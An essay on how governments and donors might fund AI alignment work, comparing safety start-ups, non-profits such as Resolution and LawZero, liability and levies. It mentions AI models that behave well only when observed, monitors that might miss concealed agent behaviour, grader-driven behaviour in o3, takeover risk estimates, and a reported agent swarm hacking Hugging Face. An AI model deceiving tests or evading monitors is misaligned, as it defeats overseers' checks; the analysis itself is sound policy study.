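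There is some evidence that people want outsiders to check AI systems. In focus groups with 35 members of the public, DSIT found that participants would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated AI developer. But they didn't want much technical detail. They looked for familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks, all of which can raise trust without making an AI system safer. The adoption argument therefore works only if somebody makes sure that the mark is hard to earn. The argument also applies to any independent checker, including a charity. It supports paying companies mainly because thousands of businesses use AI, and charities are unlikely to check all of their systems.

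Another argument is that governments cannot hire enough specialists to do the work themselves. *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, from techUK, lists skills shortages inside government, a lack of resources and a wish for independent tests among the reasons defence bodies go to outside firms. A company can pay more than a ministry and offer shares. It can also sell the same expert's time to several buyers, none of which needs that person all year.

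However, the companies are short of the same skilled staff as the government. The UK government reports that assurance firms, especially small ones, struggle to attract and keep staff with the right skills. A contract helps if the supplier can recruit someone who would never have joined the civil service. Otherwise the state is paying the supplier a margin to hire from the same candidates it was already trying to recruit.

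Frontier developers also make a version of this argument. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced its grant to the Alignment Project, concedes that the big laboratories have no particular advantage in many useful kinds of research. Outsiders find it harder to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. OpenAI wants conceptual, theoretical and speculative research from them. That is a good reason to fund outsiders, but it supports funding universities more than start-ups, because this kind of research is the hardest to sell.

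### What the products would do for alignment

Eric's list of possible companies is useful because he is frank about what customers would be buying. He expects many start-ups to begin with short-term problems and move on to long-term ones once they have revenue. Any given product may or may not help with alignment.

**Testing.** One of his proposed companies would sell software that stores a customer's tests and reruns them whenever the underlying model changes. The software would include a marketplace of ready-made tests, which could help with alignment by letting all customers use a test that one of them thought of. A shared library might have contained the test for flattery that OpenAI lacked before its GPT-4o update. A shared library would not help with a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

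Red-teaming would mostly address misuse, as Eric acknowledges. The same skills could be used to build situations that tempt a model to cheat, if a customer asked for that. He found that frontier developers, a small group of customers with large budgets, wanted red-teaming, evaluations and data labelling. He expected to compete with non-profits that offer evaluations for free.

Data labelling affects what a model learns, although it sounds the least like safety work. Experts in fields such as medicine or law would write examples of safe and unsafe behaviour for developers to train models on. Better examples could bring a model closer to what its developer intends, but they could also just make it better at medicine and law. A funder could not tell from the invoice which of these it had paid for.

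Monitoring software reads everything a model produces in use and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It has the advantage of observing real work, where a model has less reason to act as though it is being tested. Eric expected most of what customers monitor to be mundane, but thought monitoring might also give early warning of something dangerous. He also proposed software that limits an AI agent to a fixed set of actions. For example, an agent at a travel agency might be able to look up a booking and draft a refund but not send money. Both products may be worth paying for, but they control a system without changing its aims.

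**Interpretability** researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model from its internal activity. Of everything on the list, this is the most directly relevant to alignment, because it might reveal that a model is only producing what its grader will approve. Eric thought the field was at an early stage and suggested giving the software away and charging for support. Some customers would pay for help explaining individual decisions, as a lender might after refusing a loan. An explanation can satisfy a loan applicant without being nearly good enough to expose deception, so these customers may not push for the improvements that alignment requires.

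The UK government considered certifying the people who assess AI, the procedures they use, or the firms that employ them, and chose to start with the people. It does not plan to certify AI products, so a certificate would apply to the assessor and would not show whether the AI system is aligned. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports the launch of a consortium that will spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need. Certifying procedures might come later, but it is slow. One well-known cyber security scheme takes six months to a year on average.

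Insurers pay when things go wrong, so they have a reason to learn which safety measures prevent losses and to charge customers less for using them. According to techUK, insurers already consider assurance when deciding what to cover, and investors ask for evidence of it before they invest. Insurance should work well for common, visible failures, because insurers can compare claims from customers who use a measure with claims from those who don't, but a model that misbehaves only when unobserved may lead to no claims until it causes a very large loss.

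### What grants to small technology firms have achieved

The best evidence on what might happen if a government gave grants to young safety companies comes from energy. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studies awards that the US Department of Energy made to small firms under the Small Business Innovation Research programme. A first-phase award was worth about $150,000 and paid for early testing. Winners could then apply for a second-phase award of about $1 million.

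Comparing all winners with all losers would prove little, because the winners may have been better firms to begin with. Howell used the way the department chose them. Officials ranked the applicants in narrow competitions, such as one for solar-powered desalination, and a separate office decided how many awards each competition would make. The officials did not know where the line would fall. A firm just above it should therefore have been much like a firm just below it, apart from having the money. Leaving out some further controls, the calculation was:

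Y = α + τA + f(R) + βY₀ + δ + ε

The coefficient of interest is τ, the effect of winning. Y is an outcome for the firm after the competition, such as its number of patents, and Y₀ is the same measure before it. A is 1 for winners and 0 for other applicants. R is the firm's rank, counted from the award line, and f(R) controls for the effect of rank. δ covers whatever applicants in the same competition had in common, α is a constant, and ε is the variation left unexplained.

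The first-phase award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier version of the study, reports that this chance rose from 10% to 19% and the chance of earning any revenue rose from 52% to 63%. A later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019), used 5,021 ranked applications from 1995 to 2013 and found that winning increased patents, weighted by later citations, by about 250%. Revenue rose by about 15% and employment by 19%. The patent figure needs some care because the average was 12 and the median was zero, so a minority of firms did nearly all the patenting.

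The second phase cost far more and achieved much less. It doubled citation-weighted patents but had no measurable effect on venture capital, revenue or jobs. Even the patent effect may be overstated, because there were too few applicants to compare firms just above and below the cutoff, and Howell used a weaker method that tends to favour winners. The weak results were partly due to which firms applied. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her work for the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that almost 40% of first-phase winners did not apply for the second, and that these were disproportionately firms that had already found investors. The rules excluded companies that were majority-owned by investors or had changed their business strategy.

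In 2012 the Department of Energy spent $38 million on 257 first-phase awards and $112 million on 111 second-phase awards. Brown and Howell (2018) calculated in *The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes* that moving all the money to the first phase would have funded about 750 more firms. The department would have had to fund lower-ranked applicants, but Howell had found that rank did not predict how well a firm later did. This would suggest making many small, early grants for AI safety. AISI's Challenge Fund gives grants of about the right size, but companies can't apply.

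If the experts' rankings did not predict success, investors had no reason to treat an award as a mark of quality, and Howell concluded that they probably didn't treat it as one. The awards helped because they paid for prototypes. Oscilla Power, a Seattle firm that generates electricity from ocean waves, won an award in May 2011 to test its equipment and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive said the tests had helped. An investor can measure how much power a generator produces and how often it breaks down. A company could demonstrate a prototype filter for dangerous requests in a similar way, but it is much less clear what the founder of an alignment company would show.

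The effects may be smaller in AI. Brown and Howell found that the awards helped hardware firms more than software firms, and helped young firms and first-time winners most. Earlier research on the same programme was mixed. One study reviewed in Howell (2016), *Public Investment in Private R&D*, found that awards in the early 1990s replaced money that firms would have spent anyway. The same review reports that government-backed venture funds in Canada earned lower returns and displaced private investors, which could also happen if a state bought shares in safety companies.

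The results of public funding also depend on how the buyer frames the competition. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of US Air Force competition that ran side by side. In conventional competitions, officials specified what they wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In open ones, firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt the firm's technology and increased commercial innovation, but winning a conventional one had neither effect. According to the Cato Institute, the open competitions attracted firms about half as old and half as large, and more of them made software.

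This is encouraging for start-ups, and adoption by a government user is a better measure of usefulness than a patent. But a ministry that does not specify the problem cannot write the acceptance test in advance, so it has to judge each proposal on delivery. The Air Force can do this with a coating by putting it on an aeroplane.

Public money can also benefit firms that don't receive it. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* calculates that for every patent produced by firms with Department of Energy grants, others who learned from the work produced three more. If safety research spread like that, a grant to one company would help the rest of the field a good deal. Private money seems to spread knowledge less well. Howell and other economists followed researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell, and found that they published less, particularly basic research,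 and were twice as likely to be named on a patent. This was partly because companies replaced some of the lost funding and kept the rights to the results. The researchers also became about half as likely to found a high-tech company, so public research money may produce start-ups even when it goes to universities.

All these studies measure commercial success or something close to it. Howell wrote in 2014 that her results were not direct evidence about the public benefits of research, and she had no data on whether anyone used the energy technologies. The evidence from medicine is closer to what a buyer of safety would want. Cohen (2026), reviewing the small-business programme agency by agency, reports that roughly a third of the firms backed by the National Institutes of Health obtain trademarks or Food and Drug Administration clearance. Clearance means that a regulator has reviewed the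 product and allowed it on the market. AI safety companies have no equivalent to obtain. A grant programme for them could lead to as much venture capital and as many patents as the energy awards did while doing little for alignment, because neither customers nor investors can see whether a model would behave the same way unobserved.

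## The case against relying on companies

Critics object to paying safety companies because buyers cannot tell whether an alignment method works, but they disagree about what to do instead. Some want the money to go to non-profits, universities and state laboratories. Others want frontier developers to pay for the risks they create. The most pessimistic doubt that any funding programme can solve alignment in time, and worry that having one makes people feel safer than they are.

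### Why hollow tools can drive out sound ones

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, both sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average quality of the cars left on sale falls.

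Suppose two firms sell software that is supposed to catch AI agents concealing what they are doing. The effective tool rests on years of research and costs £900,000 to supply. The ineffective one costs £100,000 and catches only a few staged examples. A ministry would pay up to £1.2 million for the effective tool and nothing for the other, but the two look identical in a demonstration. If the ministry believes half the tools on the market are effective, it will pay at most £600,000 for one picked at random. At that price, the firm with the effective tool would lose £300,000, so it drops out, while the other firm would make £500,000. Once the ministry realises that only ineffective tools are left, it stops buying, so it never gets the effective tool, even though that tool was worth £300,000 more to it than it cost to supply.

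A more trusting buyer only delays this. If a share q of the tools are sound, the ministry will pay up to £1.2 million × q, which covers the sound firm's costs only when q is at least 75%. At 80%, the price could reach £960,000. The sound firm would then make £60,000 and the hollow firm £860,000, so new firms would make hollow tools until the sound share fell below 75%. A ministry that never notices this decline may be worse off than one that stops buying, because it may let an AI agent handle sensitive work while relying on a tool that detects nothing.

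Reputation and warranties don't work well for a tool that looks for concealed behaviour, because customers may not find out when it fails. The used-car trade survives partly because bad cars break down. Buyers then complain, dealers lose their reputations, and honest dealers can offer a warranty. But if the tool raises no alarm for a year, either the agent had nothing to hide or the tool missed what it hid, and the customer would not know when to claim on a warranty. The argument is much weaker for a filter against dangerous requests, which the customer can test.

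Giving the money to a non-profit changes the incentives even if the ministry still cannot judge the tool. Suppose the ministry grants £900,000 and the staff produce the hollow version for £100,000. No owner can take the remaining £800,000 as profit, so there is much less to gain from cheating.

Companies also have less freedom to stay on a problem that nobody is paying them to solve. Imagine a start-up with ten engineers, five of whom work on deception, though no customer is paying for that work. A bank offers £1 million a year for software that stops its chatbot quoting the wrong interest rate. The founders would be sensible to accept, and may need the money for wages. They move two of the five engineers to the bank's project, then two more when the bank asks for extra features. A company can gradually stop doing alignment work this way without anyone deciding that it should.

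Safety research can also make AI more capable, or at least more profitable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began largely as alignment research and went on to make chatbots much more useful. Suppose every extra month before AI surpasses human abilities raises the chance of solving alignment by half a percentage point. A technique that brings that date forward by two months would then have to raise the chance by more than one point to be worth having. Nobody knows the real numbers. Supporters of safety companies treat strong sales as a sign that a product is useful, but the products developers most want to buy may be the ones that help them move faster.

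Universities and non-profits can also speed up AI, particularly because they tend to publish their results. But they are under less pressure than companies to choose research for its commercial value, and they can withhold a dangerous result without losing sales.

### Resolution and LawZero

Two large non-profits are now trying to do alignment research outside both the frontier developers and the market. Resolution, which launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a smaller research organisation. Resolution's co-founder Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist. The non-profit hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

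Irving's main concern is that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. In an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he gave an example from about 2022. DeepMind's Sparrow model was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions, but when researchers then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The researchers could see the failure and retrain the model. Irving expects a bigger change of setting when models become more capable than the people supervising them, and by then a failure may be impossible to reverse.

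Resolution wants principled reasons to expect good behaviour in settings that nobody can test in advance. One of its approaches builds on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the more convincing side. A mathematical guarantee might show that, with enough training and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low. Researchers have such guarantees for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, which underlie today's models, and Resolution doesn't expect to prove one for them. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

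A proof that describes a safe outcome of training could still be useless if training never reached that outcome. Timaeus studies how neural networks learn, which might reveal when in training an intervention has the most effect. Debate might help settle which behaviour to encourage, a question Timaeus's work would leave open. Resolution wants both groups in one organisation so that each can fill the other's gaps. It also plans to have AI models do much of the research, with proofs and experiments as separate checks for mistakes. It accepts that all of its approaches could fail.

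This work would be hard to sell. Resolution stays outside the frontier developers partly because "we might need to yell". If it finds only obstacles to alignment, it wants to be free to publicise them. A company whose biggest customers are frontier developers would risk its income by telling them that their next model is too dangerous to build.

Resolution can afford this independence because it has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The unconditional part alone, about £80 million, is three times the Alignment Project's total.

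In September 2026, LawZero, which also has an Alignment Project grant, announced that Canada and Germany would provide it with up to C$300 million (more than US$200 million) (LawZero, 2026). This is over five times the Alignment Project's total, so most of the traceable public money for alignment is now promised to a single non-profit. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada.

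LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to control AI agents by monitoring them and limiting what they can do, but Bengio also sees it as a safer way to build advanced AI. He now believes that Scientist AI, an honest predictor, could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, the introduction to a podcast interview with him, critics also point out that frontier models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

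LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure. Taking money from two governments makes government pressure harder to avoid. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the grant as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". A ministry with that aim may eventually want a Canadian product more than a discouraging research result.

People are scarcer than money for both organisations. In an open letter published in Transformer on 8 October, Bengio (2026) called on safety-minded staff to leave frontier developers. He acknowledged that they have far more information and resources inside these companies than outside. But he argued that the developers' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that LawZero answers to no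 shareholders and needs time and people.

Irving reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that frontier developers already employ many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at a government body or a non-profit, though he thinks it would probably be bad if all those researchers left at once. Both men are recruiting, which gives them an interest in the answer, but Irving's point about diminishing returns doesn't depend on who makes it. His argument applies less clearly to a ten-person safety company, where each researcher matters a great deal.

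Irving also argues for state laboratories. He found that AISI could work closely with national security officials and policymakers, and that other governments took research more seriously when it came from a government. But he left, as did several members of the team that had run the Alignment Project. These departures may have contributed to AISI's decision not to run a second round in 2026.

### What non-profits depend on

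Resolution is starting with one funder, Coefficient Giving. It hopes to add others after it has shown some success, but until then the whole organisation would be at risk if Coefficient Giving decided to stop funding it.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives an idea of how much of the field relies on this donor. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. These totals cover much more than alignment and oversight, on which it spent roughly $12 million in 2024. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

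Most of the money that Coefficient has given away, for all causes, came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The next donors may owe their wealth directly to AI. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, they would give about $37 billion. If the shares then lost half their value, the same 10% would be $18.5 billion, and non-profits that had hired on the assumption of steady growth would have to cut staff.

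Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies being scrutinised. This could affect non-profits such as Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside organisations to analyse the attack. If Redwood's future donors held a lot of OpenAI or Anthropic shares, a sufficiently alarming report could reduce Redwood's funding.

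This conflict is milder than the one facing a company with shareholders. Donors who have already committed their shares to charity gain nothing personally from a higher price, and Anthropic's wealthy staff may disagree with one another about what to fund. Government money would make non-profits less dependent on AI share prices, which is a good reason for the state to fund some of them.

Non-profits don't remove the hidden-quality problem either, because a donor can't judge an alignment method any better than a ministry can. Coefficient confirmed a grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him about it. Coefficient has reason to hurry because it thinks advanced AI may be very close, and both grants went to people with strong scientific records. But nobody can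 establish in 12 days that a research plan will work, so a grant made that quickly relies largely on the funder's judgment of the people.

A ban on profits doesn't stop people from benefiting either. In the example above, staff who made an ineffective tool couldn't take the remaining £800,000 as dividends, but they could raise their salaries or hire more people and run a bigger organisation. They may also believe the tool works, and without customers, people may take longer to notice that it doesn't.

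Non-profits can change too. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) points out that the grant is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a non-profit, long before it became one of the biggest companies in AI.

Akerlof's argument therefore gives a public funder a reason to prefer non-profits, universities and its own laboratories for work that nobody yet knows how to check. That reason does not apply when the funder can write a good test. For example, if a ministry can measure how long skilled attackers take to get past a filter, it can buy the best filter from whoever makes it.

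### Making developers pay

Other critics object mainly to who pays for the research. They argue that taxpayer funding relieves the companies creating the danger of a cost they should bear. Krueger (2023) observes in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that safety is expensive, and that developers lack a proper incentive to pay for it when the benefit is a lower risk of human extinction, which everyone shares.

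Suppose a model has a 2% chance of doing £1 billion of damage to people who are not the developer's customers, which is an expected damage of £20 million. A £5 million safety measure that halved this chance would save the public £10 million on average. A developer that never has to compensate anyone has no financial reason to buy the measure. If the law made the developer liable for the damage, it would buy the measure, because spending £5 million would reduce its expected compensation by £10 million.

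The state could get the same measure installed with a £5 million grant, but taxpayers would pay for it. Because the developer would not have to pay for the remaining £10 million of expected damage, it could charge less for the model, and more people would use a product that is still dangerous.

Liability has another advantage for a government that can't judge safety tools. It leaves the choice of tool to the developer, which knows far more about its own model and will lose money if it picks one that doesn't work. The ministry needs courts that can establish who caused the harm, but it doesn't need to decide whether debate is a better method than interpretability.

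Legal liability works less well for the largest risks. Suppose an accident has a 0.1% chance of happening and would cause £2 trillion in damage, so the expected damage is £2 billion. A developer with £100 billion in assets cannot pay out more than that, so its expected bill is only £100 million. A measure that halved the chance of an accident would save the public £1 billion on average but the developer only £50 million, so the developer would refuse to pay £200 million for it. A severe enough accident might also leave no working court in which to sue.

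Victims also need to find out that an AI system harmed them. Bengio has argued for pairing liability with transparency rules that would require developers to publish their safety plans and protect staff who report problems. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the signatories of an October 2026 open letter also want developers to make AI breaches public. Disclosure would help even when nobody sues, because other developers could check their own models for the same fault.

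A levy is easier to collect than damages because nobody has to prove harm. The government could charge every frontier developer a share of its revenue and spend the money on outside research. At 0.1%, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would pay $10 million a year, more than the $7.5 million that OpenAI volunteered for the Alignment Project. Developers could not stop paying when they disliked the findings. But a flat levy charges a careful developer the same rate as a reckless one, and the government would still have to decide which research to fund. Although a levy would make the funding fairer, it would not make it easier to tell which developers' safety measures work.

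With mandatory testing, a developer would have to pay for certain tests and could not release a model until it had passed them. This could be very good for safety companies, since the law would make developers their customers, but it would reward whatever the tests measured. If a test couldn't distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only under observation, developers would be paying for a certificate that gave little evidence of safety.

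The best reply to all three proposals is that they mostly encourage developers to use existing safety measures, and someone still has to invent better ones. Even with liability, each developer has a reason to wait for a rival to pay for research that they could all use. A government can both fund this research now with grants and use liability to push developers to adopt the results later. It could also recover the cost of the grants through a levy.

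Passing these laws may be the hardest part. California's Senate Bill 1047 combined liability with transparency and had wide support in the legislature, but nearly all of the US technology industry opposed it, according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Bengio, who supported both ideas, wrote in his October letter that he did not believe governments were on track to regulate enough in time, even while the companies were asking for regulation. If he is right, a ministry that withholds grants because developers ought to pay for the research could end up without the research or the laws.

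### Whether any programme can finish in time

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, led alignment work at OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

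A few days later he put the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than 1%. He told Patel (2026) that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September, when he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

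Public grants move slowly by comparison. AISI took about seven months from launching the Alignment Project to announcing its awards. An identical round opened in December 2026 would fund projects starting around July 2027, and those lasting one or two years would finish between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Irving said in June 2026 that he expected superintelligence in two to three years, which is the same period. After the projects finished, developers would still need time to build any successful method into their training.

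Some critics therefore consider the choice between companies and non-profits minor. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) argues that unless society takes the problem dramatically more seriously, people will solve alignment before superintelligence arrives only by luck. He doesn't see how the chance of extinction could be below 25% on the current path. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions", according to the published text of his speech.

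Dickens's argument could equally support a much larger research programme or none at all. The case that funding does harm also depends on the claim that safety research makes dangerous development look acceptable. A minister can point to a grant programme when asked what the government is doing about AI, and a developer can point to the resulting papers. The British government has already presented alignment research as a way to build trust and speed up the adoption of AI. That makes sense if the research succeeds, but people may trust the systems even if it fails.

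*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, where "P(doom)" means the probability of an AI catastrophe, describes a good outcome in which researchers design safety checks and governments enforce them. Developers that fail the checks have to slow down, which gives researchers more time, and developers that try to evade them pay public fines and lose customers. The article argues that research without enforcement has no such effect, so it recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, with money taken from research if necessary.

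The false comfort that a grant programme creates could outweigh the benefit of its research by making a slowdown in AI development less likely. Suppose that a slowdown would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and that the programme's research would cut it by 0.1 points. The programme would then do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of a slowdown by more than one percentage point. Both effects are small, and nobody has measured either. A small programme that ministers advertise heavily is the most likely to do net harm, because it offers a lot of reassurance for little research.

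Even the strongest opponents of the race for superintelligence may support alignment research. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that researchers don't need ever more powerful models to study, because today's models already do many worrying things that nobody can explain, and researchers could learn a great deal by working out why. On this view, a government could consistently fund alignment research while pressing for a halt to new models.

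The pessimists may also be wrong about how hard the problem is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes a researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer, however, argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Even a 5% chance of extinction would justify far more research than governments now fund, provided the research could reduce it. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo calls it unreasonable to consider technical progress hopeless, because people have often underestimated how quickly scientific knowledge would grow.

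Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive could also be wrong, and Irving allows that it could take 10 to 20 years. A project that finishes in 2029 would be too late under his main forecast but early under the slower one, so a funder that considers both possible has reason to back some work that produces results quickly and some that takes longer. Resolution hopes that automation will help with the quicker work but is not confident that this will work in time.

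Irving also thinks failed research can help bring about a slowdown. If a team showed that a popular training method has a fundamental flaw, governments would have a much better argument for stopping a developer from relying on it. He wants governments to slow AI development now and also fund a wider range of research. Britain's recent behaviour is mild evidence against the idea that funding makes governments complacent. By November 2026 it had run the Alignment Project for over a year, yet it was calling for global action on AI, and AISI was warning publicly that existing safety methods have significant limits.

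A funder can reduce, at little expense, the risk that ministers and developers treat the money spent as a measure of safety. AISI could do this by announcing failed projects as prominently as it announced the 60 awards. The Alignment Project's terms already allow it to pay a team whose method turns out not to work.

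## What has become of companies founded to make AI safe

Critics of AI safety companies say that when such a company needs money, it almost always drifts into work that makes AI more powerful. Supporters reply that a handful of cases is too few to show a pattern, and that a company that drifts may still use its influence well. Eight organisations provide some evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic now train frontier models. Safe Superintelligence and Conjecture set out to work on the core problem of making AI safe. Goodfire, Irregular, Gray Swan and Apollo Research offer tools or tests.

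### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges and the stated aim of developing AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". In 2019 it said it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, and set up a for-profit arm. By 2024 Microsoft alone had reportedly committed more than $13 billion, according to Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law review article on the legal structures of such companies.

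In mid-2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, whose job was to stop AI from disempowering humanity or wiping it out. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team, which no longer exists, received about 1–2%.

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that by his rough count only 16 of the 30 people who had worked on the safety of AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, were still there. Those who left OpenAI did not necessarily leave the field, and Leike, for example, went to Anthropic.

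OpenAI still publishes safety research, some of it embarrassing to the company, such as its account of GPT-4o's flattering responses. Whether it has drifted from its founding purpose depends partly on what one measures. Suppose a laboratory's safety spending grows from $5 million of a $10 million budget to $500 million of a $50 billion budget. That spending has risen a hundredfold, but its share of the budget has fallen from 50% to 1%. Someone who mainly wants new safety methods would welcome the change, while someone who thinks the other $49.5 billion is creating the danger would not.

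A group of OpenAI employees led by Dario Amodei left to found Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they were worried about how OpenAI was balancing safety and profit. Its first big investors were known for their concern about AI catastrophe. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million round, and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led one of $580 million. The median start-up raised $11 million at the first of those stages and $23 million at the second. Google, Salesforce and Zoom joined a later round of $450 million.

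Anthropic now sells access to its Claude models and competes with OpenAI to build the most capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *AI #195* that Anthropic was due to list on the stock market on 19 November 2026. In February, Amodei spoke of "incredible commercial pressure", according to a news report that Weiss cites.

Critics cite Anthropic most often, because its founders left one company over safety and built another that also advances the frontier of AI. Supporters point out that it has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. That is evidence that a large company can influence AI policy, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic can align its models.

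### Two attempts at the core problem

Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and led its superalignment team, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. They promised to build a safe superintelligence without revenue targets or the distraction of launching products. The company has raised more than $7 billion, nearly 200 times the Alignment Project's total, at a valuation of $32 billion. By July 2026 it had released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

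Safe Superintelligence has no customers whose demands could divert it from its goal, so it has avoided the kind of drift that critics describe. But it has published nothing that would let outsiders judge whether its research is making AI safer. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, invested in July after a rare look at the company's secret work, and reported significant research milestones. Those milestones could be advances in capability rather than safety. Nvidia also supplies the chips for Safe Superintelligence's next experiments, so it gains from the project's growth even if the safety research fails.

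A lack of customers didn't keep the founding team together either. Gross, who was chief executive, left in 2025 for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory.

Connor Leahy and colleagues founded Conjecture in London in 2022 as a for-profit alignment company, with venture capital backing from investors including Gross. It began with interpretability and theory, then in 2023 turned to "cognitive emulation", which means building AI systems that reason in steps people can follow and that are good at a task for the same reasons a person would be. The appeal is similar to that of LawZero's Scientist AI. If the approach worked, a buyer could inspect the reasoning instead of relying on tests of behaviour.

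Conjecture also released an automatic transcription tool. Transcription has nothing to do with alignment, but the tool wasn't necessarily a sign that Conjecture had drifted from its purpose, because it had planned from the start to pay for its research by selling products. Since the tool competes with those of much larger firms, the founders have to spend time on a business they don't care about before it pays for their research. A research grant would avoid this problem.

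### Sellers of tools and tests

The other four organisations made narrower promises, which were easier to keep.

Irregular, which AISI hired when the company was called Pattern Labs, tests how well AI models can attack computer systems and how well defences hold up. It announced $80 million of investment in September 2025. It has published a system for scoring the difficulty of hacking challenges, which helps testers judge how significant a model's success is. Irregular has mostly kept working on the problem it started with, but because that problem is security, its history offers little evidence about whether an alignment company would do the same.

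Gray Swan grew out of Carnegie Mellon University and sells protection against attacks on AI systems. It also runs competitions in which members of the public try to make models misbehave. Its founders helped develop "circuit breakers", a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to produce something harmful. One of them, Zico Kolter, is on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent. OpenAI presumably wanted him for his expertise, but his two roles create a potential conflict of interest whenever OpenAI chooses among suppliers of safety tests.

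Apollo Research, which started in 2023 as a non-profit, does work much closer to alignment, testing whether models deceive people or pursue hidden aims. Working with a developer has not stopped it from publishing awkward results. Its study with OpenAI of how o3's behaviour depended on what the grader rewarded reflected poorly on OpenAI's training. Only the two organisations know whether they left other results unpublished.

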